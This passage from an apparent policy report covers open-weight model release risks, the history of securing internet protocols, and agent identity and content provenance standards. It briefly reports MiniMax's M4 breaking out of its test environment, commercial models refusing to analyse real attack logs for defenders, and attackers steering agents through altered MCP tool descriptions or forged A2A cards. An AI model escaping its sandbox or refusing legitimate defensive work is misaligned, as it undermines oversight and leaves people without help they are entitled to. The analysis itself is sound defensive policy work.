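| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 62% | 39% | 15% |
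| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

On these figures, publication helps defenders more than it helps the most capable attackers, which supports openness, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. People who call the marginal risk small may be thinking of foreign intelligence agencies, while those who call it large may be thinking of amateurs. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, and finds that each can be best depending on the assumptions.

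The marginal-risk argument is strongest for models that are less capable than those already available. It provides no reassurance about the first open model to cross a threshold, which by definition has no open substitute. A government can accept the argument for nearly every release and still want a rule for that first model.

### Defence, research and concentration

Hugging Face's response to the break-in of July 2026 is the best evidence that open models help defenders. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacking AI agents, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack code. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model. Running it on their own machines also kept sensitive records away from outside companies. ORF Middle East argues that lists of approved users cannot solve this problem, because nobody knows who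 will be attacked next.

In a reply quoted by The Next Web, the critic Papadatos argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Admirers of the Hugging Face case also draw too broad a conclusion from it. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models, so the case supports publishing models like it, but not publishing every model immediately. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested open model in reserve.

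A developer could instead give selected defenders a new model before publishing it. This helps only if they install better protection before attackers get an equivalent and before the public release. In Commey's model, if defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is again the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2, and λ is 0.95. Kimi K3's eleven days would give them a 6 percent chance of finishing first, even if every defender had used the hosted version from the start. Thirty days would give them 15 percent, and six months 52 percent. A short delay is enough to test a model but rarely enough to prepare for it.

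Withholding weights also hinders research. AISI's own staff, for example, need them for some safety studies. A rule that applied only above a threshold would still let researchers do most of this work on older and weaker models, though these may not show the dangerous behaviour that researchers most want to understand. Governments could require developers to give independent researchers secure access to the restricted models to study that behaviour.

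Concentration is a harder problem. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that most countries can't train advanced models, and that only 30 had public cloud regions with AI chips in 2024. If developers stopped publishing weights, these countries would depend on a few foreign companies and those companies' governments. The American order of June 2026, which barred foreigners from two leading models overnight, shows this worry is realistic. Closed developers also profit from restricting access, so they may favour more restriction than safety requires. Commey adds that open developers have the opposite incentive, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

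Publishing weights reduces this dependence but does not end it. A country that downloads Kimi K3 still needs a large cluster of chips and relies on Moonshot for the next version. Governments that want a narrow rule against releasing the weights of dangerous models could offset some of the harm by guaranteeing other countries access to hosted models. That access would be less secure than owning a copy, because a later government could break the guarantee.

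### Developers who do not join

A norm among some developers does not bind the rest. Gomes argues that no single country can contain open models, and that restrictions may push users towards places where nobody monitors them. R1 supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules, but not what happens when a developer withholds the weights of a dangerous model. Some would-be misusers would give up, though others would find another route.

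Gomes prefers controls built into chips, which could in principle govern what people do with published weights. But these controls cannot yet replace decisions about release, because most chips already sold lack them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can still help after publication, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

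Arithmetic supports the doubts about voluntary norms. If six developers can build a model above some threshold and each independently has a 90 percent chance of withholding it, the chance that all six withhold it is 53 percent. A norm can still be worthwhile if it delays the first release by some months, because defenders can use the time.

The odds would improve if fewer parties had to agree. Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open models, and their government already registers open releases. An understanding between the US and Chinese governments could therefore cover most of the important developers. It may be easier to reach than a limit on training because both countries could keep building better models. But a single release from a third country could make it fail.

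### Near the threshold, or past it?

In June 2026 the security writer Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that open models had already caught up with the leading models. He agreed with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, that nobody could keep powerful attack tools out of the wrong hands any longer. Tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest that this conclusion was premature, because the model failed completely at the most serious task on which the leading models often succeeded.

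The evidence since then is more worrying. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. In December MiniMax reported that M4 had found many previously unknown serious flaws and broken out of its test environment, though the company held back some abilities from the public version. Open models' ability to carry out computer attacks is probably now close to the level that caused alarm in April, and may have reached it.

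Tests of ability alone can't settle the question, because a threshold is supposed to mark a level of danger. For instance, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds on them might fail against a defended network. Four kinds of measurement would help most.

| Measurement | Threshold is probably still ahead if | Threshold is probably behind us if |
|---|---|---|
| The best open and closed models take the same tests with no safeguards, in each risk area | Open models fail the tasks that first caused alarm | They pass them reliably |
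| People with modest skills attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task | An open model helps little more than a search engine | It lets many of them succeed |
| Investigators record which models real attackers used | Attackers rarely needed an open model | Open models made possible attacks by people who had no other route |
| Researchers time attackers and defenders after the discovery of a flaw | Defenders usually install the fix first | Attackers usually have a working attack first |

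The last measurement would also help governments choose a response. If attackers using models that anyone can already download usually strike before fixes are installed, stricter release rules will not change that, and governments would do more good by spending money on installing fixes faster.

Computer attacks may be a poor guide to other dangers. AISI warns against applying its measured lag to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that shows how readily the model answers, not how useful its answers would be. Governments should run the same tests for biology soon, because a release rule is most useful where no open model has yet crossed the threshold.

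## How internet protocols were secured after they had spread

A developer who has published a model's weights cannot make anyone install a fix. The engineers who built the early internet faced a similar problem. By the time its security flaws mattered, millions of computers outside their control were using their protocols, the shared rules by which machines exchange data. Engineers did eventually add security to email, domain names, routing and the web, but the work took decades and the results range from nearly complete to very poor. People who design protocols for AI agents sometimes cite this history to argue that security has to come first because nobody can add it later, which overstates the difficulty.

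### What the early designs did not check

The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), published in 1982, lets the sending computer supply the sender's address and gives the receiving computer no way to check it. Klensin (2008) acknowledged in *RFC 5321 SMTP*, a later version of the standard, that such mail "inherently cannot be authenticated" in transit. Criminals can therefore write to a bank's customers in the bank's name, and spammers can hide where their messages come from.

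The domain name system (DNS), introduced in 1983, translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A user's computer normally sends its query to a resolver, a server that looks up the name and stores the answer for later queries. In the original design, a resolver accepts the first reply that appears to match its query. If an attacker's forged reply arrives before the real one, the resolver stores it and directs everyone who looks up that name to the wrong machine. Researchers demonstrated this attack in the early 1990s and again in 2008, according to DNSSEC Deployment's *DNSSEC History Project*. One of them, Steve Bellovin, described it in a 1990 paper but did not publish the paper until 1995, according to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards. *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name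 System (DNS)* (Atkins and Austein, 2004), the IETF's finished account of the dangers, came out about ten years after its engineers had started work on a defence.

Routing has a similar flaw. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first published in 1989, to announce to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses they can reach. The neighbours normally accept these announcements and pass them on. In 2018 attackers used false routes to intercept traffic meant for Amazon's DNS service and stole cryptocurrency over two hours. In 2020 the Russian operator Rostelecom announced addresses that belonged to more than 200 other networks, and the disruption lasted about an hour, according to Ayuda.la's *RPKI in Latin America*. Many incidents are probably accidents. According to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, China Telecom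 caused several major leaks between 2010 and 2019, but no Chinese telecoms company has been involved in one since China Telecom joined a routing-security initiative in 2020.

### Four retrofits and how far they have spread

Each retrofit adds a way to check what computers previously took on trust.

- **DNSSEC** adds digital signatures to DNS answers. Each level of the system vouches for the key of the level below, so a resolver can check an answer all the way from the root.
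- **RPKI** (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) lets the holder of an address block sign a statement of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the statement.
- **SPF, DKIM and DMARC** work together on email. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM attaches the domain's signature to each message. With DMARC, the domain's owner can ask mail providers to quarantine or reject messages that fail these checks.
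- **HTTPS** encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, which proves its identity with a certificate.

| Retrofit | Original protocol | Retrofit available from | Latest adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Web, 1991 | 1995 | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome, a level it reached around 2020 |
| RPKI | BGP, 1989 | 2012 | 67% of address blocks, July 2026 |
| Email authentication | SMTP, 1982 | SPF 2006, DKIM 2007, DMARC 2012 | 52% of 1.8 million leading domains have a DMARC policy and 23% enforce one, 2026 |
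| DNSSEC | DNS, 1983 | 2005, with signatures at the root from 2010 | 7% of domains, 2025 |

The web figure comes from *HTTPS by default* (2025), by Thompson, Acer and colleagues on Google's Chrome security team. The routing figure comes from Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) gives a lower figure of 60.3 percent for February. The two routing sources count somewhat different things, but China also signed most of its routes in the months between them.

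The email figures come from a count by the security company EasyDMARC (2026). Most DMARC policies request no action from mail providers. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, finds that 458,467 of the top million domains publish a policy and that 46.9 percent of those enforce it fully. That is about 21 percent of the million, close to EasyDMARC's result.

People often quote a higher number for DNSSEC. Resolvers check signatures for about 36 percent of users, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). But CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* points out that this figure mostly reflects which resolver an internet provider has chosen, while the 7 percent reflects what domain owners have done. The latter share is only somewhat higher among large sites, at 18 percent of the top 1,000 domains, according to Jantzen and Thomassen's *Towards an Industry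 Best Practice for DS Automation* (2025).

A signature protects people only if someone checks it, so the two DNSSEC figures have to be multiplied. The result is about a 2.5 percent chance of protection for a user and a domain picked at random. For routing, Kentik finds that announcements that contradict a signed statement rarely reach more than a third of the internet. With 67 percent of address blocks signed, a network and a block picked at random have about a 45 percent chance of protection from such an announcement. Both estimates ignore how much traffic each domain or block gets, which makes a large difference. In May 2024, just over half of routes were signed, but the signed routes carried 70.3 percent of the traffic in Kentik's data, according to the Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*.

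### Who pays and who benefits

Leslie Daigle of the Global Cyber Alliance, in a talk for the North American address registry ARIN, called securing the internet a collective action problem. That description fits DNSSEC. A domain owner who uses separate companies for registration and DNS service may have to copy DNSSEC key information from one to the other by hand. ICANN SSAC's *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026) says this can take up to four steps and calls the process a significant obstacle. The owner then has to replace keys from time to time, and a mistake can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. This work protects about a third of visitors against an attack that most sites never notice.

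HTTPS has also made DNSSEC less urgent. An attacker who forges a DNS answer can send people to a fake site, but the site will usually lack a valid certificate. Victims of the 2018 cryptocurrency theft had to click past a browser warning. This protection is incomplete, since an attacker who controls a site's traffic can sometimes trick a certificate company into issuing a certificate, but it leaves site owners with less to gain from signing their DNS records.

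Signing a route has a more direct reward. Once a few large networks reject false announcements, anyone who signs gets some protection for their own addresses, even if nobody else signs. It can also take little effort when one organisation does it for many. Between April and July 2026, China's national registry raised the country's coverage from 4 to 81 percent by publishing statements for its big telecoms companies. One signed file grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975. North Korea has signed all its routes and South Korea almost none, so technical skill does not decide how much a country signs. A small sample of 905 domains reported on CircleID showed a similar pattern for DNSSEC, with higher adoption among government sites outside the United States (34 percent) than among the largest cloud companies (20 percent).

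Routing security is still incomplete, and the remaining parts are harder because they need almost everyone to take part. Networks accept unsigned routes because rejecting them would cut off a large part of the internet. A participant on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2026) thought this would change only once coverage passed 95 percent, and that this was years away. RPKI also checks only which network a route starts from, so an attacker can pose as a neighbour of the rightful network and claim to pass its traffic along. In *ARIN at CHI-NOG 13*, Mattke (2026) asked an ARIN instructor what prevents an attacker from posing as the legitimate origin, and the instructor answered, "Nothing." A newer system that checks the path covers about 2.5 percent of networks, according to Ipregistry.

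### What gatekeepers can and cannot require

HTTPS shows how quickly a retrofit can spread when conditions change. In 2015, twenty years after it became available, it accounted for 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Chrome, and five years later for nearly all of them. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance had made encryption more popular. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically in late 2015, and in 2018 Chrome started labelling every unencrypted site "Not secure". Browsers also offered a faster version of the web's protocol only over encrypted connections. These changes overlapped, so the adoption figures can't show how much each contributed. But free certificates and browser warnings reached site owners who had never been interested in security.

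A gatekeeper can't impose a strict requirement at the start, though. In 2025 Google announced that Chrome would ask users' permission before opening a public site without HTTPS, beginning in October 2026. Chrome does not repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly, and in a trial the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same rule would have produced far more warnings, and many people might have turned them off or changed browsers. Chrome could be strict only because most sites had already switched. The remaining few percent still matter because an attacker needs only one insecure page load.

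For email, the requirement was too weak. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to have a DMARC policy. The number of policies jumped, but many senders satisfied the rule with a policy that requests no action against mail that fails the check. The Internet Society found that the share of policies that were enforced had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. Enforcement is riskier for senders because it can block legitimate mail, such as a newsletter that another company sends on their behalf. Klensin objected to restrictions on sender addresses for this reason in 2008, calling them "largely misguided". The IETF has since become more favourable to such restrictions, and in May 2026 it put DMARC on its formal standards track (Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*).

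ARIN (2026) reports that a growing number of internet providers require customers to use RPKI to secure routing. DNSSEC has no comparable enforcement, since all major browsers open unsigned domains.

### Could the first designers have done it?

People began sending email between computers in 1971, five years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. This made it possible to check a stranger's signature without first sharing a secret. All four retrofits except SPF rely on that ability. Engineers could in principle have used signatures in SMTP in 1982, but computers were slow, and an American patent covered RSA, the best-known method, from 1983 to 2000.

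Government limits on cryptography were a further obstacle. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned a professional society that publishing research on cryptography might break arms-export law, and the United States classed strong encryption as a munition until the 1990s. These limits mainly concerned secrecy, so they were less of an obstacle for email, DNS and BGP, which chiefly needed signatures, than for the web. American companies could at first export browsers only with deliberately weak encryption. In 2015, long after that rule had ended, researchers found that attackers could still force many servers to use the weak encryption.

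The lack of institutions may have mattered more than the lack of mathematics. A signature is useful only if the recipient knows whose key made it. DKIM publishes its keys through DNS, which did not exist when SMTP came out. RPKI depends on five regional registries that record who holds which addresses. The first opened in 1992, three years after BGP appeared.

A more secure design might also have lost to a simpler one. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* argues that prioritizing reliability over security was reasonable at the time and helped SMTP spread. Its main rival, X.400, was developed by the international telecommunications bodies and gained extensive security features in 1988. X.400 lost, but it was complicated and expensive in other ways too, so its failure is only weak evidence that security features would have kept SMTP from spreading.

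The designers of DNS made one easy choice that helped later, which was to let domain owners publish extra records. DNSSEC, SPF, DKIM and DMARC all use such records. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep technology easy to control. The designers could do it in 1983 without foreseeing spam or waiting for better cryptography.

### What the delay cost

Delay made these protocols more expensive to secure and left people exposed for decades, but it seldom closed the option for good. In the worked example, that means q, the chance that the option survives, was close to 1. Acting early can still be right in such a case. Let k be the cost of a late retrofit, and let f be the share of the avoidable damage that happens before the retrofit is finished. The expected cost of waiting is then

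0.2 × (k + 2 + 18f),

compared with 1.4 for installing the mechanism at once. If a late retrofit costs no more than an early one, so that k is 1, acting early is better when f is above about 22 percent. If it costs three times as much, the figure is 11 percent. SMTP had been in use for 24 years before the first SPF standard, and BGP for 23 years before RPKI, so a large f is plausible, although nobody has added up the damage.

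A secure design may lose to a simpler rival, which reduces the advantage of acting early. Suppose k is 1 and half of the avoidable damage comes before the retrofit is finished, so waiting costs 2.4. If a secure design costs 1 to attempt and its failure leaves everyone waiting for a retrofit, it is worth trying only if it has a better than even chance of being adopted.

Email may have lost the chance to adopt some stronger forms of security. Klensin wrote that real email security comes from senders signing the message itself. Software for this has existed since 1991, but few people use it, partly because both the sender and the recipient need it. DMARC can confirm that a message came from a company's domain, but not who wrote it. If early email had required personal signatures, people might now have better protection, or they might have chosen a different system.

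The internet is also an easier case than AI chips, because free tools and mild pressure could persuade most people who ran old servers to upgrade but wouldn't work on a chip smuggler. Most of those people had nothing against better security and just had little reason to spend time on it.

DNSSEC may soon provide a test of how much the effort of a retrofit matters. Several national registries, including those for Switzerland and Sweden, already pass key information along automatically. Many of the countries that do this have high adoption, but Sweden's registry also gave discounts for signed domains, so automation may not be the only cause. Registries for .com and similar domains need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, before they can do the same, and .com alone has 159.4 million domains, or 42 percent of the world's total. The IETF published the technical guidelines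 in July 2026. If ICANN approves automation and signing then rises as steeply as HTTPS did, the work involved was probably the main obstacle. If the share of signed domains stays near 7 percent, the more likely explanation is that owners gain too little from signing, in which case easier tools will not be enough.

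## Identity for AI agents and provenance for AI content

Recipients of early email had no way to check who had sent it. AI has brought this problem back for both agents and content. Agents, AI systems that act for a user through other software, often use services without showing who they are or whom they act for. People often can't tell whether a person or a model made a picture or text. In both cases, engineers are adding checks after the technology has spread. Earlier retrofits to the internet worked best where a few gatekeepers could require them and early adopters benefited without waiting for everyone else. Agents mostly meet these conditions, but content meets them less well, partly because nobody can go back and record how an old photograph was made.

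### How agents use tools and each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools. The application contains a client, which connects to a server, a program that offers tools such as a database search. They work together as follows:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs.
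2. The AI model reads the descriptions and picks a tool.
3. The client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs.
4. The server does the work and returns the result, which the model reads before its next step.

A missing login matters little if the server runs on the user's own computer, because outsiders can't reach it. If the server is on the internet, anyone who finds it can list and use its tools. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) adds that models treat tool descriptions as trustworthy, so an attacker who alters a description may be able to steer the agent.

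The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Each agent publishes a "card", a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations behind the protocol, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to other companies' apps. A forged card could send a task, and the user's data with it, to an attacker. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, therefore added signed cards, but signing is optional. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, developers who use the AG2 framework have to turn on signing and signature checking separately.

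### Security after launch

The first version of MCP required no authentication for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to MCP's origins as a tool for local use. Four months after the first version, the maintainers added a framework based on OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access. The user logs in to an authorization service and approves the client's request for access. The service then gives the client a token with limited permissions. The client sends this token to the server with each request, so the server never sees the user's password.

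| Revision | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication |
| March 2025 | OAuth framework, with automatic registration recommended for clients the service has never seen |
| June 2025 | Each token works for only one named server |
| November 2025 | Clients preferably identify themselves by a web address, with automatic registration as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Clients must verify the login service's identity when it supplies one, and automatic registration is on its way out |

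Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization "OPTIONAL", so developers can follow the newest specification and publish servers that anyone can use, as many have done.

| Survey | Servers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Knostic, 2025 | 119 checked, of 1,862 found | All listed their tools without a login |
| Censys, April 2026 | 12,520 | 687 advertised control of the underlying system |
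| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 7,973 | 41% had no authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% used fixed keys |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 | 92% had no OAuth |

The first survey is Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* and the second is Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. The results do not show a trend, because the researchers found servers in different ways and tested different things. A server without OAuth may still require a key, as 29 percent did in the third survey. An open server may also hold nothing valuable. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

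Adding OAuth did not make servers safe either. The same researchers found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers with OAuth that they examined. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6 percent. The sample included only servers that offered automatic registration, so we can infer little about other servers from this figure. But it does suggest that the March 2025 recommendation was poor.

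### The chance to fix MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a large installed base. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a fourfold rise that year. But the installed base is also easy to replace because its servers change often, whereas people left email servers running for decades. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the official registry, found that the median project had updated its code only 16 days earlier. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later, though some may only have been offline.

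MCP also has gatekeepers, since a few companies make the most popular AI applications and most developers build on the official development kits. If those kits required a login by default for any server on the internet, new servers would get one even if their developers never thought about it. Partial adoption helps too, because a login protects a server's data even if no other server has one.

The July 2026 revision is good evidence that the maintainers can still make large changes. It broke compatibility with earlier versions 20 months after the protocol's launch, and the main kits supported it the same day. The maintainers do not want to repeat this, and when announcing the revision they promised at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, and said they expected later versions not to require such rewrites (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers need that stability,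 but it will make a rule requiring authentication harder to introduce later than it would have been in July 2026.

### Knowing whose agent it is

A token shows that a client may use a server, but a shop, bank or investigator can't necessarily learn from it which agent is acting or who is responsible for that agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of a system, such as one chat session, an identifier linked to information about it, including any safety certificates and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They thought identifiers would be most useful where an agent could do a lot of harm, for instance when it makes payments or contacts people.

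*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and other colleagues, describes identifiers as one part of a larger set of shared systems. Some of these systems would attribute an agent's actions to a user or company, others would shape how agents interact, and others would detect harmful actions and help undo them. The paper suggests building on existing login systems such as OpenID, so that a user could give an agent limited authority without handing over an account.

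Later proposals tie the identifier more closely to the software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) would give each agent a short-lived identity linked to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model. Other systems would check this identity at every critical operation, so an operator could cut off an altered agent. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly wants each agent to have its own credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system that runs it.

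Official standards for AI agent identity are at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still leaves open whether a practical demonstration will follow. In August an intelligence official said that government agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

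Identifiers are harder to spread than logins, because an agent's developer gains little from an identifier that no website asks for, and a website that turns away agents without one loses customers. Payment companies are the most promising candidates to require identifiers, since they already decide whose transactions to accept and bear some of the cost of fraud. They could apply pressure gradually, as browsers did with HTTPS, by charging more or asking for extra confirmation when an agent has no identifier. Google and PayPal are already extending A2A with a protocol for authorizing agents' payments.

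### Signed records for content

The main standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or program that follows it does the following:

1. It writes statements about the file, such as the device and time, or that an AI model generated the picture.
2. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file's contents.
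3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

A viewer's software checks the signature and the hash, and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted signers. The record survives if people copy the file intact, but it is lost if they take a screenshot or upload the file to a platform that discards such data when it compresses pictures. A signer can also hide an identifier in the picture itself, so that software can find the record in a database when the file no longer carries it.

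A valid signature shows who vouched for a file but doesn't prove that its content is true. For example, a photographer can use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen, and the resulting photo will have a valid signature.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive copying that strips a signed record. Google's SynthID marks images with one neural network that changes pixels slightly and another that detects the changes. Both are trained on images that have been cropped, compressed or similarly edited, so ordinary editing is unlikely to remove the mark. Deliberate attacks are more likely to succeed. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2023) showed that adding noise to a picture and having an image model reconstruct it removed the watermarks tested, with little visible damage.

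For text, SynthID changes how a model picks each token. In a simplified version, the program draws two candidates using the model's normal probabilities. A secret key and the four preceding tokens assign each possible token a 0 or a 1, as if by a coin toss. If the candidates' numbers differ, the program keeps the one with a 1. Otherwise it picks either. Two different candidates produce a 1 three times in four, and two identical ones produce it half the time. If c is the chance that both draws give the same token, the average over a long text is

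0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − c),

compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. With c at 0.5, the average is 0.625. In a text of 400 tokens that is five standard deviations above chance, which is very strong evidence. In 25 tokens it is only 1.25, which is almost none. Predictable text, such as a famous quotation, has a c close to 1 and can hardly carry a mark at all. The real system runs many such rounds for each token, so it needs less text.

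Each score depends on five consecutive tokens. If an editor replaces 10 percent of the tokens at random, about 59 percent of the scores are unchanged. If the editor replaces 30 percent, about 17 percent of the scores are unchanged. Translating the text removes nearly all of the watermark. The watermark does not seem to make the writing worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) compared nearly 20 million marked and unmarked responses from Google's Gemini and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings.

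### Adoption by cameras, generators and platforms

Leica sold the first camera with C2PA signing in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon later added it to some professional models. Phones matter more because people take most photographs with them. Google's Pixel 10 has signed pictures by default since 2025, but Apple's iPhone camera did not do so that year.

Companies that make generators have moved faster. OpenAI has attached C2PA records to images since early 2024, and Google had put SynthID watermarks on more than 20 billion pieces of content by November 2025. Smaller companies were behind. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately.

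Provenance records have failed most often at the platforms. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign of the video's origin, and it put that in the description. Viewers see a record only if the file has one, the upload preserves it and the platform displays it. If each step worked half the time, viewers would see a record on one picture in eight.

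### The labelling laws

Two laws now push companies to close these gaps. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark their output so that software can detect it, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to mark their output and offer a free detection tool. It covers pictures, video and audio, but not text.

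| Duty | First date | Date after changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU: new generators mark output, and publishers disclose deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| EU: generators already on the market mark output | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| California: large generators mark output | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| California: large platforms show provenance data and do not knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 | Unchanged |
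| California: new cameras and phones can sign pictures | January 1, 2028 | Unchanged |

The EU's 2026 amendments postponed most rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, but Article 50, which requires AI-generated content to be marked, kept its August date (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Older generators got four more months to add marks, and on December 2 BriefTea reported in *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* that marking had become compulsory. The duty has already changed what companies do. In August, Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

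California's sequence is sensible because it regulates generators, platforms and cameras in turn, and each controls a different step. A federal law overriding state AI rules could still block the later duties.

Neither law can do much about image models that people have already downloaded. Article 50 of the EU law applies even to open-source systems, but a user can remove the code that marks the images. In the original Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, this meant deleting one line. A mark built into a model's weights is harder to remove, but it has to be added before the developer publishes the weights.

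### What a missing signature means

A newspaper that signs its photographs can benefit at once, provided its readers can check the signatures. Drawing conclusions from an unsigned picture is much harder. Suppose one picture in ten is fake and no fake carries a valid camera signature.

| Share of genuine pictures with a signature | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
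| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

Even when half of genuine pictures are signed, an unsigned one is only slightly more suspicious than it would be if none were. If every phone sold from 2028 signed its pictures and people kept their phones for four years, half of the phones in use would sign pictures by the end of 2029 and nearly all by the end of 2031. A missing signature on a new picture could not become strong grounds for suspicion until about then, and only if platforms preserved the signatures.

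Watermarks are better at labelling the large volume of harmless AI content than at catching fraud. If 10 percent of pictures were fake and generators marked 90 percent of the fakes, the chance that an unmarked picture was fake would be about 1 percent. But that assumes the marks are missing at random, and someone who wants to deceive people will choose a generator that leaves no mark.

Pictures taken before signing became common will never have a signed record of their capture. An archive can sign an old photograph today, which proves that the file exists now and that the archive vouches for it, but not that a camera took it in 1995. In the terms of the worked example, the chance that this option survives falls to zero once someone takes a picture without signing it. The loss grows with every unsigned picture, though most will never matter. It would be worst for evidence of crimes or wars,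 so the strongest case for acting early is for equipping journalists, investigators and police first.

### Privacy, small developers and weak standards

Privacy is the most serious objection to both systems. If an agent kept one identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records and follow its user from a pharmacy to a political group. A signed photograph could lead a government to the person who filmed its police. Designers can reduce both risks: agents can use a new identifier for each task, and C2PA does not require the photographer's name. The Pixel 10 uses a fresh key for every picture, so nobody can link two pictures through their signatures. But investigators can trace a harmful agent only if someone keeps a record linking its identifier to the user. That party could misuse the record or have it stolen, much like the agencies that would have held the Clipper chip's keys.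 This is a good reason to limit traceable identifiers to payments and other high-stakes actions, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

Small developers may struggle to pay for certificates and audits and to keep up with repeated changes to a specification. In the MCP registry the median project has one "star", a user's mark of approval, so people with little time for security probably wrote many of the servers. Free, automatic certificates largely solved this problem for HTTPS. California's threshold of a million users exempts small generators, but it also makes it easier for would-be deceivers to work out where to find unmarked tools. Photographers with old cameras are also at a disadvantage because, as the table above shows, their honest but unsigned pictures look more suspicious as more people adopt signatures.

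Early standards can also be weak, and the evidence on how easily they can be corrected is mixed. MCP's maintainers began phasing out automatic registration 16 months after recommending it. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera had not properly authenticated. Nikon could fix the camera, but revoking the certificates also removed the proof of authenticity from genuine photographs, which their owners could not retake. A standard for content therefore needs more testing before it spreads than a standard for agents does.

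### Signs that a window has closed

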